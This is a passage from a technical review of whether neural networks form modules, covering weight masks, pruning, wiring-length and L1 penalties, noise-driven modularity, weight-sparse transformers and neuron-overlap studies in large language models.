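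Their explanation is that to share an adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to it in the same format and send each result to the right output. In an ordinary network, the weights that carry information also transform it, and the loss doesn't reward using the same format for both pairs, so learning a second adder is easier than learning to route both pairs through one.

Csordás and colleagues made reuse easier still in an experiment with scrambled digits. Each new task rearranged the pixels in a different fixed way, so a network needed only a new first layer to undo the change. They gave every task its own first layer and froze the weights that earlier tasks had used, but left them available. The later layers could in principle have served every task unchanged, but the tasks shared fewer than 20 per cent of the weights until the network ran out of free ones. Sharing increased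 greatly when the researchers initialised each new mask with a bias towards the old weights.

The lack of reuse also appeared in language-like tasks. The SCAN dataset tests whether a network can translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Csordás and colleagues trained networks on all types of commands, then trained masks on a subset in which "jump" occurred only by itself. With these masks, accuracy on combinations with "jump" fell sharply, even though the examples with other verbs should have preserved any shared rule for "twice". In the LSTM, the mask had deleted almost half of the final-layer weights that produce the jump action. The network had apparently learned separate weights for particular combinations.

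For image classifiers, the masks gave different results from Hod and colleagues' clusters. Csordás and colleagues trained masks on nine of the ten classes of photographs and deleted the weights that the network did not need for those nine. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60 per cent in a small convolutional network and by almost 100 per cent in the deeper ResNet-110. Accuracy on the other classes fell little. When airplanes were the missing class, the network tended to classify them as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

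The two results are compatible, since a cluster of units can serve every class while some of the weights in it serve only one. The mask experiment may also exaggerate the separation. When a mask is trained on images without airplanes, deleting any weight that makes the network more likely to predict "airplane" can lower the loss, even if that weight has other uses.

### Recovering a task's parts by pruning

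A method that requires the researcher to name the functions in advance can't discover an unknown structure. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) wanted to recover the hierarchy of a task from a network that had learned the task. They began with small logical functions whose structure they knew.

In one task, two outputs depended only on the first two inputs, and two others only on the last two. Patil and colleagues measured the link between an input and an output by multiplying the absolute weights along each path and adding up the products. In networks with one hidden layer, links within each half of the task were significantly stronger than links between the halves. With two or three hidden layers, they found no significant difference, although the networks solved the task perfectly.

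This result is compatible with the double-addition experiment, where separate inputs and outputs led to separate weights, because the two methods measure different things. In the rotated copying network, the links from x₁ to y₁ and from x₁ to y₂ both have a strength of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, even though the paths to y₂ cancel, because the measure uses absolute values. Weight masks still find two disjoint sets of weights in this network. Deep networks trained on separable tasks may be similar, with hidden units that mix the tasks' inputs but outputs that don't depend on the other task's inputs.

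Another function had 16 outputs that all depended on the same intermediate results, which a hidden layer of three units followed by one of two could compute. Patil and colleagues confirmed that a network this small could learn the function, but wider trained networks spread the calculation over nearly all their units, however many they had.

Their remedy is to prune and retrain repeatedly. They first remove whole units, starting with those whose activity has the least effect on the loss. When the network can no longer match its original accuracy, they return to the last version that could and remove fewer units at a time, until they can't remove even one more. They then remove connections in the same way, starting with the smallest weights. It helps to remove units first. Pruning connections alone separated the two halves of the first function but did not reduce the second to its three shared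 units, perhaps because it thinned out every unit's connections before any unit could take on the whole intermediate result. Finally, an algorithm groups the units in each layer that lead to similar sets of later units, and merges groups across layers if most of their connections run between them.

The procedure worked well on the logical functions under several conditions:

- The network had to be deep enough. With fewer layers than the function has levels, several subfunctions merged into one module.
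- Many outputs had to use a subfunction. If only a few did, computing them separately could require no more connections than sharing.
- The subfunctions had to have mostly separate inputs. As their inputs overlapped more, the method became less likely to distinguish them.

The method also worked on images. In networks that had to name two digits side by side, it found two completely separate modules in 33 of 36 trials. In a harder task, networks had to convert the two digits to binary numbers and combine these in three logical functions. The method usually found the three output modules, but it found the two digit recognisers only in deeper networks and seldom assigned the middle layers correctly. Patil and colleagues used different thresholds for the image tasks and the logical functions, so applying the method to an unfamiliar task would probably require some tuning.

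These networks were not modular before pruning, so pruning and retraining created modules rather than revealing existing ones. The procedure resembles the connection costs in the previous section because it keeps accuracy fixed and removes whatever the task doesn't require. The resulting modules reflect a property of the task and provide little evidence of how the original network solved it.

### Two networks, one skull

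Comparing an ordinarily trained network with a better-organised one that computes the same thing helps show what plain training lacks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) took its better-organised networks from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A small network generated each image by computing each pixel's colour from its position. The site showed 15 images at a time, and a visitor chose the parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated the networks' weights and sometimes added units and connections. The search had no target, and one lineage happened to produce a picture of a skull.

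Kumar and colleagues rewrote the evolved skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network with the same layers from new random weights, using gradient descent, to reproduce the skull. The two networks' images looked identical. Because the only inputs are positions, one can also draw each hidden unit's activity as a picture and see the whole computation.

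In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and different units corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network had a patchwork of irregular patterns and produced a symmetric image only at the output. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, one changed the height of the mouth and another closed an eye, while the rest of the skull stayed much the same. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the skull and broke its symmetry.

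They call the trained network's organisation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because separate calculations produce the left and right sides, when one could serve both. It is entangled because features that ought to vary independently affect each other. They hypothesise that training towards a single fixed objective tends to produce such networks, and that this could limit how well the networks generalise and learn new things.

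The trained network might still be well organised along combinations of units, like the rotated copying network. Kumar and colleagues looked at the combinations that account for most of the variation in activity, and changed the weights in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved one varied in meaningful ways. This makes a simple rotation an unlikely explanation for the disorder, but the directions of greatest variation need not be the ones that separate functions. A stronger test would be to learn a rotation that separates functions, of the kind that revealed hidden modules in networks trained on cognitive tasks.

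The evidence is also limited to three images, the skull and two others, and the comparison relies largely on looking at pictures. Kumar and colleagues chose which weight changes to show, but they published the full set and say that their selection is representative. They got similar results when they repeated the skull experiment with the more common ReLU units.

Even if the difference is real, its cause is unclear, because the two networks differ in more than whether they had a target. The evolved network grew from a small one, and its layered version lacks most of the possible connections, whereas gradient descent could use all of them. Kumar and colleagues could not remove this difference, because gradient descent failed to reproduce the image when they used the evolved wiring. Visitors may also have selected for evolvability. A network whose mutants are recognisable variations on a skull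 gives a visitor more to choose from than one whose mutants are noise, so its descendants are more likely to survive. Kumar and colleagues avoid attributing the difference to gradient descent itself, and expect evolution towards a fixed target to have similar effects.

In a theoretical response to the hypothesis, *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the two kinds of network as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. They give the same outputs on the data, but can behave differently when someone changes their internal states. On this view, no test of accuracy on the same data could distinguish them, and the weight changes are better evidence than the identical skull images.

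### Separation without reuse

Ordinary training produces some separation, but how much depends heavily on where information enters and leaves the network. The two additions had their own inputs and outputs and ended up with largely separate weights, while addition and multiplication had to share theirs and remained partly entangled. Kumar and colleagues found little separation in the skull network, where every feature depends on the same three inputs and appears in the same outputs. The tasks and methods differ too much to establish a firm rule, but the pattern fits Csordás and colleagues' conclusion that the location of inputs and outputs matters more than the similarity of the operations.

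There is much less evidence for reuse, which can mean two things. A network can compute a result once and use it for several outputs, as in Patil and colleagues' logical functions. Ordinary classifiers probably do this to some extent, since the clusters that Hod and colleagues found served many classes. A network can also apply one operation to different inputs, as a programmer does by calling the same function twice. Neither the double-addition networks nor the trained skull network did this. Pruning can't make a feed-forward network do it either, because each connection carries information from one fixed place to another. Patil and colleagues therefore exclude this kind of reuse from their definition.

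The usual modularity scores don't penalise a lack of reuse and may even reward it. Two separate copies of an adder form two clean modules, with a high Q, a low n-cut and a perfect double dissociation, while a single shared adder would connect the two calculations. The duplication doesn't reduce accuracy on a fixed task. But if the goal changed so that both sums had to follow a new rule, a network with two adders would have to learn the rule separately in each, which a shared adder could avoid.

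## Which training pressures make gradient-trained networks modular?

Ordinary training does little to make a network keep its parts separate or share them well. A regulariser, which is a term added to the loss or noise added during training, can encourage either. Researchers have tried penalising connections, adding noise to the units, and training networks on several tasks at once. Penalties on connections made evolved networks more modular, but evolution can delete a connection with a single mutation. Gradient descent changes each weight in small steps, so the effect of a penalty depends on how strongly it pushes already small weights toward zero.

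### L1 and L2 penalties

A penalised network minimises

error on the task + λ × penalty

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The L2 penalty is the sum of the squared weights, Σ w², and the L1 penalty is the sum of their absolute values, Σ |w|. The L2 penalty pulls a weight towards zero with a force of 2λw, which fades as the weight shrinks, so unneeded weights become small but rarely vanish. The L1 penalty pulls with the same force λ on every weight, however small. A weight therefore ends at zero unless it reduces the error by more than λ per unit of its size.

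The L1 penalty is lower for the modular copying network in the first section than for the rotated one, although their L2 penalties are equal. The modular network has four weights of 1 across its two layers, for an L1 penalty of 4. The rotated network has eight weights of 0.71, for a penalty of 5.66.

### Charging for the length of wires

*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) introduces brain-inspired modular training. The method starts from a symmetry of ordinary networks. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes neither the loss nor the usual penalties. In a brain, the same swap would change the length of the wiring and therefore the resources it requires.

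Their method gives each unit a position. The layers form parallel rows, with the units of each layer spread evenly along a row. The penalty on the weights is

Σ d × |w|, with d = A × (distance along the row) + y

where y is the gap between rows and A sets the price of distance. With A = 0 this is an ordinary L1 penalty. In several experiments they set A to 2 and y to 0.1, so a connection that runs straight to the next row has a length of 0.1 and one that crosses the whole width has a length of 2.1. If the two channels of the copying network lie at opposite ends of the rows, the penalty is 0.4 for the modular network and 6.2 for the rotated one. The distance term thus turns a 1.4-fold difference under L1 into a 16-fold difference.

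Gradient descent can get stuck with long connections, because moving a unit's function to a better-placed unit would require changing many weights together. Every 200 steps, the method therefore picks the units with the largest total weights and swaps each with another unit in its layer, choosing the swap that shortens the wiring most, if any does. A swap doesn't change what the network computes.

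Liu, Gan and Tegmark tested the method on formulas with a known structure. When the two outputs were x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, the trained network split into two parallel modules, one for each output. On a regression problem with two separable parts, an L1 penalty alone produced a fairly sparse network that was not modular and had a higher test error than the network trained with distances and swaps.

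Another network was trained to output x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One of its layers ended up with only three active units, one for each square, and all the outputs used them. The wide networks in Patil and colleagues' experiments showed no such sharing before pruning. Here the penalty favored sharing because computing x₁² three times takes more connections than computing it once.

The method somewhat reduces performance. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent. On a formula for the distance between two points, the error rose about elevenfold, from 0.00012 to 0.0013, but was still small.

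Modules in a network's wiring don't always have separate functions. One network that learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59 formed three parallel branches. Removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent, which suggests that the branches work together on each case rather than dividing the cases among them. Liu, Gan and Tegmark compare this to voting.

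### Modules laid out in space

*Growing Brains* (Liu, Khona and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to recurrent networks, with their 400 hidden units placed on a square grid. The networks learned 20 simple tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks combine operations from a common pool, so a network could in principle have one group of units for each operation and use that group in several tasks.

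After training, about 100 units accounted for most of the performance. The researchers grouped these units by the tasks in which their activity varied most. To test whether units in the same group lay close together, they counted the units with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours and measured how widely each group was spread. They compared the results with 10,000 random rearrangements of the important units. Networks trained with the distance penalty had far fewer isolated units and more compact groups than the random arrangements. Networks trained with only an L1 penalty, or with no penalty, did not differ from the random arrangements.

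The experiment shows that a wiring penalty brings units with similar functions together in space, but it doesn't show that L1 networks lack modules. L1 doesn't penalize distance, so a unit's position has no effect and nothing pushes the network to pass a test based on position. Q and n-cut ignore position, and an L1 network could have strongly connected groups whose members are scattered over the grid. Because the researchers did not silence the groups, the experiment also doesn't show what each group is needed for.

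With units on the square grid, networks trained with distances combined accuracy and sparsity better than L1 networks did. When the units lay along a line, or when the networks learned a harder set of 84 tasks, the two methods did about equally well.

### Can sparsity separate functions without distances?

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) tested L1 more directly in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*. Their feed-forward network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It received two numbers, a and b, as seven binary digits each, and had to output the last seven binary digits of each of a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The five calculations shared the inputs and hidden layers but had separate output units. The penalty was the average of |w|^γ within each table of weights, summed over the tables, so γ = 1 gives an L1 penalty and γ = 2 an L2 penalty.

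To find out what each weight did, Shi and colleagues set it to zero and recorded how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule, they selected the most important quarter of the weights in every layer. They then calculated what share p of a selected weight's importance belonged to each of the five rules, and scored the weight as

(Σ p² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5)

A weight that matters equally to all five rules scores 0, and a weight that matters to only one scores 1. If one rule accounts for 60 per cent of a weight's importance and the other four account for 10 per cent each, the weight scores 0.25. A layer's specialisation is the average score of its weights, with important weights counting more.

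Without a penalty, the median specialisation in the deepest layer of hidden weights was 0.28 across 30 runs. The median rose to 0.48 at a penalty strength of 1 and to 0.88 at a strength of 5 (equivalent to a coefficient of 1 in the loss). Raising the strength to 10 brought no further gain, with a median of 0.87. If the rest of a weight's importance is spread evenly over the other rules, the rise from 0.28 to 0.88 means that the share belonging to its main rule grew from 62 to 95 per cent.

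The first layer remained much less specialised, and the second was in between. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers compute features that several rules can use, while the rules' effects are easier to separate in later layers. As in ordinarily trained networks, separation depended on where information entered and left. The rules shared their inputs but had separate outputs, and the layer nearest the outputs separated most.

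The score includes a weight's effect on a rule only if that effect is in the top quarter for that rule, which could make weights look more specialised than they are. But this can't easily explain the rise, because the cut-off excluded little in strongly penalised networks, where far fewer than a quarter of the weights had any measurable effect on a given rule.

Shi and colleagues also tested whether the weights selected for one rule could perform it alone, by deleting all the others. With a penalty strength of 5, the remaining network was nearly as accurate on that rule as the full network, and less accurate on the other rules. Without a penalty, more weights were selected, but they did not fully preserve performance even on their own rule. An L2 penalty of the same strength also produced larger sets of weights that performed worse, and the deeper layers were less specialised.

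The separation was only partial. In a further experiment that weighted one rule five times as heavily as the others in the loss, a part's relative accuracy on its own rule exceeded its average on the other rules by 0.16 to 0.19 in the clearest cases. Such gaps are bound to look small because Shi and colleagues count correct binary digits, and a random guess gets about half of them right.

Finally, they built a(a + b) from parts that the network had learned for other rules, without training them further. In one arrangement, the addition part computed a + b, and the multiplication part received the result together with a. In the other, two parts computed a² and ab, and the addition part combined them. At strengths of 5 and 10, both arrangements were at least as accurate on average as the full network was on a(a + b).

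Recombination also worked for networks trained without a penalty, although their parts were much larger. So the penalty made the parts compact but wasn't necessary for reusing them. The researchers also did the routing themselves, rounding each intermediate result to zeros and ones and presenting it in the format of an ordinary input. Csordás and colleagues identified this routing step as the reason networks learn a second adder instead of sharing one.

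### When sparse networks are not modular

Qian and colleagues trained a linear network with 32 hidden units to copy four inputs to four outputs. In their network, however, the L1 penalty made the weights sparse but did not divide the hidden units into groups by input. In networks with three nonlinear hidden layers, the penalty left so few connections that the measure of clustering became unstable.

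Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. Qian and colleagues looked for groups of units that receive input from the same sources, and they rescaled each unit's incoming weights to the same overall size. A unit with negligible weights then counts as much as one that contributes to the output, which could obscure a division among the few contributing units. Shi and colleagues measured each weight's effect on the outputs and gave important weights more influence. The tasks also differed, so these experiments can't establish how often L1 produces structural modules. In both studies, though, L1 removed connections and L2 did little to separate functions.

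### Language models with few connections

The sparsest networks in this line of work are small language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between token positions, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code with a hard limit on the number of non-zero weights (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each table and set the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also limited the number of units active at a time to about a quarter of the total.

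They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to end a string of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit (a set of units and their connections) that still performed well when every other unit was frozen at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Disabling a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact severely harmed performance on its task.

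The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark is small enough to describe in full. One unit in an early layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones. An attention layer uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

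A compact circuit is not necessarily a module. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses only 9. The other 32 link these components to the rest of the model, so the components may well take part in other computations. The components that count nested brackets have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues did not compute Q or n-cut, and they acknowledge that many units still serve several purposes, especially in the circuits for harder tasks. Their models are easier to take apart than dense ones, but that is a weaker property than being divided into modules.

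Researchers also dispute whether the circuits show what the full model does. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, though the advantage was clear on only two of three tasks. But the search for circuits also succeeded on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

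In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people. The search for a circuit used only examples in which the two had different genders, and it often found one that failed completely when their genders were the same. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81 per cent in those cases, so it must have worked differently from the circuit. These results are evidence against the method of extracting circuits, not against sparse training.

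Gao and colleagues have one piece of evidence that doesn't depend on the extracted circuit alone. The bracket circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause errors. The full model made these errors, and so did dense models of similar ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits and reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse transformers can be explained one by one, far more than in dense models.

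Gao and colleagues estimate that training and running a sparse model takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense one of similar ability. Allowing fewer non-zero weights in a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the predictions better, but they had not managed to keep the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

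### How noise turns into a penalty

Noise can favour separate channels without any explicit price on connections. The derivation by Qian and colleagues begins with a hidden layer in which unit j has activity h_j and sends it to output i through a weight w_ij. During training, they add a random number to each unit's activity. It averages zero and has a variance of

σ² × |h_j|^α

where σ is the strength of the noise and α determines how it depends on activity. Additive noise (α = 0) is equally large in quiet and active units. With Poisson noise (α = 1) the variance grows in proportion to activity, roughly as it does in the firing of real neurons. With multiplicative noise (α = 2), the typical size of the noise is a fixed percentage of the activity.

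The noise shifts each output by the sum of the units' random numbers, each multiplied by its weight. Since the random numbers are independent, products of two different ones average to zero when we square this sum. Only the squared terms remain, so the expected increase in the squared error is

σ² × Σ w_ij² × |h_j|^α

summed over all outputs and hidden units. Training with noise therefore amounts to training with this expression as a penalty. For additive noise, |h_j|^α is always 1 and the expression becomes σ² Σ w², the L2 penalty, which a rotation leaves unchanged. For the other two kinds, a weight costs more when it belongs to a more active unit.

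The copying networks show how much difference this makes. The table gives the penalty for σ = 1.

| Noise | Inputs | Modular network | Rotated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | any | 2 | 2 |
| Poisson | 3 and 1 | 4 | 4.24 |
| Poisson | 3 and 0 | 3 | 4.24 |
| Poisson | 3 and 3 | 6 | 4.24 |
| Multiplicative | 3 and 1 | 10 | 10 |

A rotation doesn't change the sum of the squared activities, so multiplicative noise never favours the modular network over the rotated one in these linear networks. Poisson noise favours the modular network when only one input is active, and the rotated network when both are equally active. This agrees with the training results of Qian and colleagues, in which one linear network remained mixed under multiplicative noise and another became modular under Poisson noise when each example had only one non-zero input.

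### Why nonlinear units matter

With nonlinear units, Qian and colleagues did not need such inputs. They added noise to the network described in the first section, which had mixed four unrelated functions when trained without noise. Its units passed positive sums on unchanged and multiplied negative ones by 0.1. The connections in every layer divided into four groups, one for each function, under Poisson or multiplicative noise but not under additive noise.

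There is no complete proof of why nonlinearity has this effect, but Qian and colleagues think the nonlinearity and the units' biases are probably both essential. A hand calculation shows one way they could work together. Suppose a unit's output can't be negative and the inputs vary evenly between −1 and 1. A unit that carries one input then needs a bias of 1 to keep its signal from going negative, and its squared activity averages 1/3 + 1 = 1.33. A unit in the rotated network carries either 0.71x₁ + 0.71x₂ or 0.71x₁ − 0.71x₂. Both range from −1.41 to 1.41, so the unit needs a bias of 1.41, and its squared activity averages 1/3 + 2 = 2.33. For both units together, the multiplicative penalty is 2.67 in the modular network and 4.67 in the rotated one. The penalty is higher in the rotated network because mixing the inputs widens the signal's range, so the units have to be more active to carry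 it.

In deeper networks the noise spreads from layer to layer, which makes the exact penalty complicated, so Qian and colleagues instead summed the penalties for each pair of neighbouring layers. Networks trained with this sum and no noise again became modular. A penalty on activity alone also produced modules but left some units permanently silent. Penalising the product of weights and activity mostly avoids this, because a unit with small outgoing weights incurs almost no penalty for being active and can therefore be used again later. Networks of tanh or sigmoid units, whose outputs level off for large inputs, became less modular, as the researchers expected from the derivation. Dropout, which a later section covers, acts like multiplicative noise and also led to modular connections.

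The network still mixed channels when the task required it, despite the penalty. In one experiment, the task required rotating two of the four inputs into each other before applying the functions. The network mixed them in its first layer and kept four separate channels after that. When the task required mixing two of the results instead, the channels stayed separate until the last layer.

### What noise-driven modules cost

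Training with stronger noise made small networks more modular but less accurate, even when they were tested without noise. Replacing the noise with a penalty avoids randomly disturbing training, but it doesn't remove the need for data. The number of examples needed for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of independent inputs.

Qian and colleagues explain this by the network's need to discover which inputs each output depends on. To learn that the first output doesn't depend on the second input, for example, it needs nearby examples that differ in that input. If m examples are enough to learn a function of one input, the number needed to discover D separate functions is on the order of D × m^D. With m = 10 and D = 4, this is about 40,000. A network built with four separate channels could learn the same functions from about 10 examples, because each example contains a value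 for every function.

Once modules exist, they can make up for some of this drawback. Qian and colleagues built a network with a separate module for each of two inputs and trained it on a bell-shaped function, using only points where the inputs had the same sign. In most runs, it also predicted the function correctly where the signs differed, whereas fully connected networks did not. In two or three runs out of 20, the modular network learned another function that fitted the training points equally well but was wrong elsewhere. Qian and colleagues suggest that brains avoid having to search for modules by inheriting ones that have already evolved.

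### Does learning several tasks create modules?

There is some evidence that training a network on several tasks gives it a separate part for each. Yang, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) trained recurrent networks on the 20 cognitive tasks that *Growing Brains* later used. According to Liu, Khona and colleagues, units involved in the same subtask formed clusters with similar patterns of activity. But the units in these clusters were not strongly connected to one another. The clusters can also depend on which inputs occur together, so they may disappear when the inputs change.

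The type of unit may matter here too. In Saha and colleagues' networks, silencing single units separated two functions with softplus units, which never give a negative output, but not with tanh units. Qian and colleagues found a similar contrast under their penalty, with modules clearest in units that don't level off. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that these contrasts have the same cause.

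Training on several tasks is not enough by itself to make a network modular. The unpenalised networks of Shi and colleagues and the noise-free network of Qian and colleagues learned several tasks at once and remained largely mixed. Like the rotated copying network, a mixed network can perform all its tasks perfectly, so training on the sum of their losses does not push it towards modularity.

Training on several tasks may create pressure for modularity when a network's capacity is limited. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Task-structured modularity emerges in artificial networks and aligns with brain architecture*, studied recurrent networks that learned many tasks. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, modularity depended on the demands of the tasks, how much the network could represent, and how its connections grew. When Wu and colleagues kept the learned pattern of connections but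 reset the weights and retrained the network, modular patterns improved learning, particularly when capacity was limited. This agrees with Béna and Goodman's experiments, in which two modules specialised only when units or the connections between them were scarce.

### Making mixing costly

The pressures that produced modularity gave mixed solutions a higher loss than separate ones. L1 and wiring penalties do this because a mixed network needs extra connections, and noise does it because mixing requires extra activity in nonlinear units. Training on several tasks does not by itself raise the loss of mixed solutions unless the network has too few units or connections for all the tasks.

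A penalty on mixing also has to be strong enough to guide training. L1 already favours the modular copying network, but in larger networks L1 alone did not reliably lead gradient descent to modules. Liu, Gan and Tegmark got the clearest modules by also penalising longer connections more heavily and swapping neurons' positions. Too strong a penalty damages performance because it also applies to useful connections and signals.

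Penalising mixing favours shared parts only where sharing reduces the number of connections, as it did for the three squares. The benefit of sharing is less clear for the two additions in Csordás and colleagues' experiment, because a shared adder would remove one set of weights but need extra connections for routing. If the two pairs enter at opposite ends of the network, a penalty on wire length could favour two local adders over one shared adder.

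## Do large language models contain modules?

A large language model learns grammar, arithmetic, facts about physical objects and much else from a single objective, predicting the next token. Its loss does not explicitly penalize connections or their length, so nothing obvious in its training should keep these abilities separate. The human brain does separate some of them. For example, damage to the language areas of the left hemisphere can severely impair a person's language while sparing formal reasoning. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models separate the same abilities that the brain does, and concluded that they do.

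### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Neuroscientists have identified separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning, reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about other people's minds. Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks and assigned each to one of these four domains. Every task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, which changes the correct answer.

| Domain | Tasks | Example of a pair | Answers |
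|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | "The keys on the table" / "The key on the table" | are / is |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 / 130 − 129 | 3 / 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | a rubber duck dropped in a bath / an iron chain dropped in a pool | floats / sinks |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali won the competition / Ali lost it | joyful / sad |

The assignment is partly a hypothesis, because many of these tasks have never been tested in a brain scanner. Han and colleagues gave the tasks to six models from four families (Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama), with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each model, they used only the pairs in which it answered both versions correctly, and they excluded any task where it did so on fewer than 60 per cent of pairs. Guessing would get both versions right on 25 per cent of pairs.

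### How attribution patching finds the important neurons

Han and colleagues studied the hidden units of the feed-forward layers, which they call neurons. Each model has between 1.3 and 2.5 million of them. One could test whether a neuron matters for a problem by replacing its activation with the one it has on the other version of the problem and seeing how the model's answer changes. Doing this for every neuron would take over a million runs per problem, so they used an approximation called attribution patching.

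1. Run the model on both versions and record each neuron's activation, z, at the last token before the answer.
2. Measure how strongly the model prefers the original answer, as the difference between its scores for the original and alternative answers.
3. Calculate the gradient, g, which is the rate at which this preference would change if the neuron's activation rose slightly. The method that supplies gradients in training gives g for all neurons at once.
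4. Give each neuron the score (z_original − z_alternative) × g.
5. Add up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task, and select the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest totals.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2.0 after "keys" and 0.5 after "key", and a gradient of 0.4 for preferring "are" to "is". Its score is (2.0 − 0.5) × 0.4 = 0.6. A neuron that distinguishes the two nouns without affecting the verb has a gradient of 0, so it scores 0. A neuron whose activation is 2.0 in both versions also scores 0, however much the model depends on it.

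The score is exact only if the preference changes in proportion to the activation, which is rarely true over large changes. Han and colleagues therefore used the score to select neurons, which they then tested by ablation.

### Shared neurons and shared damage

For each pair of tasks, Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons selected for both by the number selected for at least one. This overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. It was higher within domains than across them in all six models and all four domains. They also used an algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on the overlaps. The groups agreed well with the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

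The ablation experiment used one task to select neurons and another to test the model. While the model worked on a problem from the second task, the experiment replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of that problem. If these neurons carry the information that decides the answer, the model should tend to give the wrong one.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in that domain (points) | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains (points) |
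|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| Average over all pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

The average of 25.9 depends heavily on formal reasoning, which has 20 of the 46 tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs. If each domain is weighted equally, the average is about 19 points. The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant, so the evidence for a separate social component is the weakest of the four.

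Han and colleagues also illustrate the separation with one longer answer about how a rubber band ages in a hot car. When they set the language neurons to zero, the model's physics stayed correct but its grammar got worse. Setting the physical-reasoning neurons to zero left its sentences grammatical but made its conclusions wrong. This has the form of a double dissociation, though it is a single example.

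### Do the tasks create the pattern?

Tasks in one domain resemble one another, so the same neurons might respond to them even in a model that cannot do the reasoning. As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a small, early language model with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly in 77 per cent of the language pairs but in only 3 to 9 per cent of the reasoning pairs. The reasoning scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions.

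The overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. When Han and colleagues left out the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant. GPT-2 separated language from reasoning but barely separated the three kinds of reasoning from one another. The data and method alone therefore don't produce the full pattern.

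The control provides weaker evidence about what does produce it. GPT-2 is about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so it differs from them in much more than its ability to reason. There is also little for attribution patching to measure in a model that barely distinguishes the two versions of a problem. A better comparison would be a large model early in its training, before it can solve the tasks.

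Han and colleagues also measured how similar the tasks' prompts were in four ways, from counting shared words to comparing the meanings of whole sentences, and grouped the tasks by each measure. These groups matched the four domains less closely than groups based on neuron overlap did, with agreement scores of 0.04 to 0.39 compared with 0.78. Tasks in the same domain also shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts predicted. But this excess was 0.14 standard deviations after adjusting for sentence meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the cruder measures. Similar meaning may therefore account for a considerable part of the neuron overlap within domains.

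The check also compares prompts but not answers. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number and several social tasks end in an emotion, and attribution patching measures the neurons just before the answer, so some of the shared neurons may help the model produce a type of answer rather than perform a type of reasoning. In the smaller networks described in earlier sections, functions also separated most clearly near the networks' outputs.

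### How much of the model separates?

An overlap of 12.9 per cent means that two tasks in the same domain share only about 23 per cent of their selected neurons, even though some of these tasks are the same sums written in digits and in words. Two tasks from different domains share only about 6 per cent, but that is still around 60 times what two random selections from the whole model would share. Some of this excess arises because the selected neurons are concentrated in the middle and later layers. The selections look more like 46 overlapping sets, with greater overlap between similar tasks, than like four separate blocks.

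The separation also depends on how many neurons count as important. The ablation figures in the next table come from one model, Qwen2.5-32B, and give the four domains equal weight.

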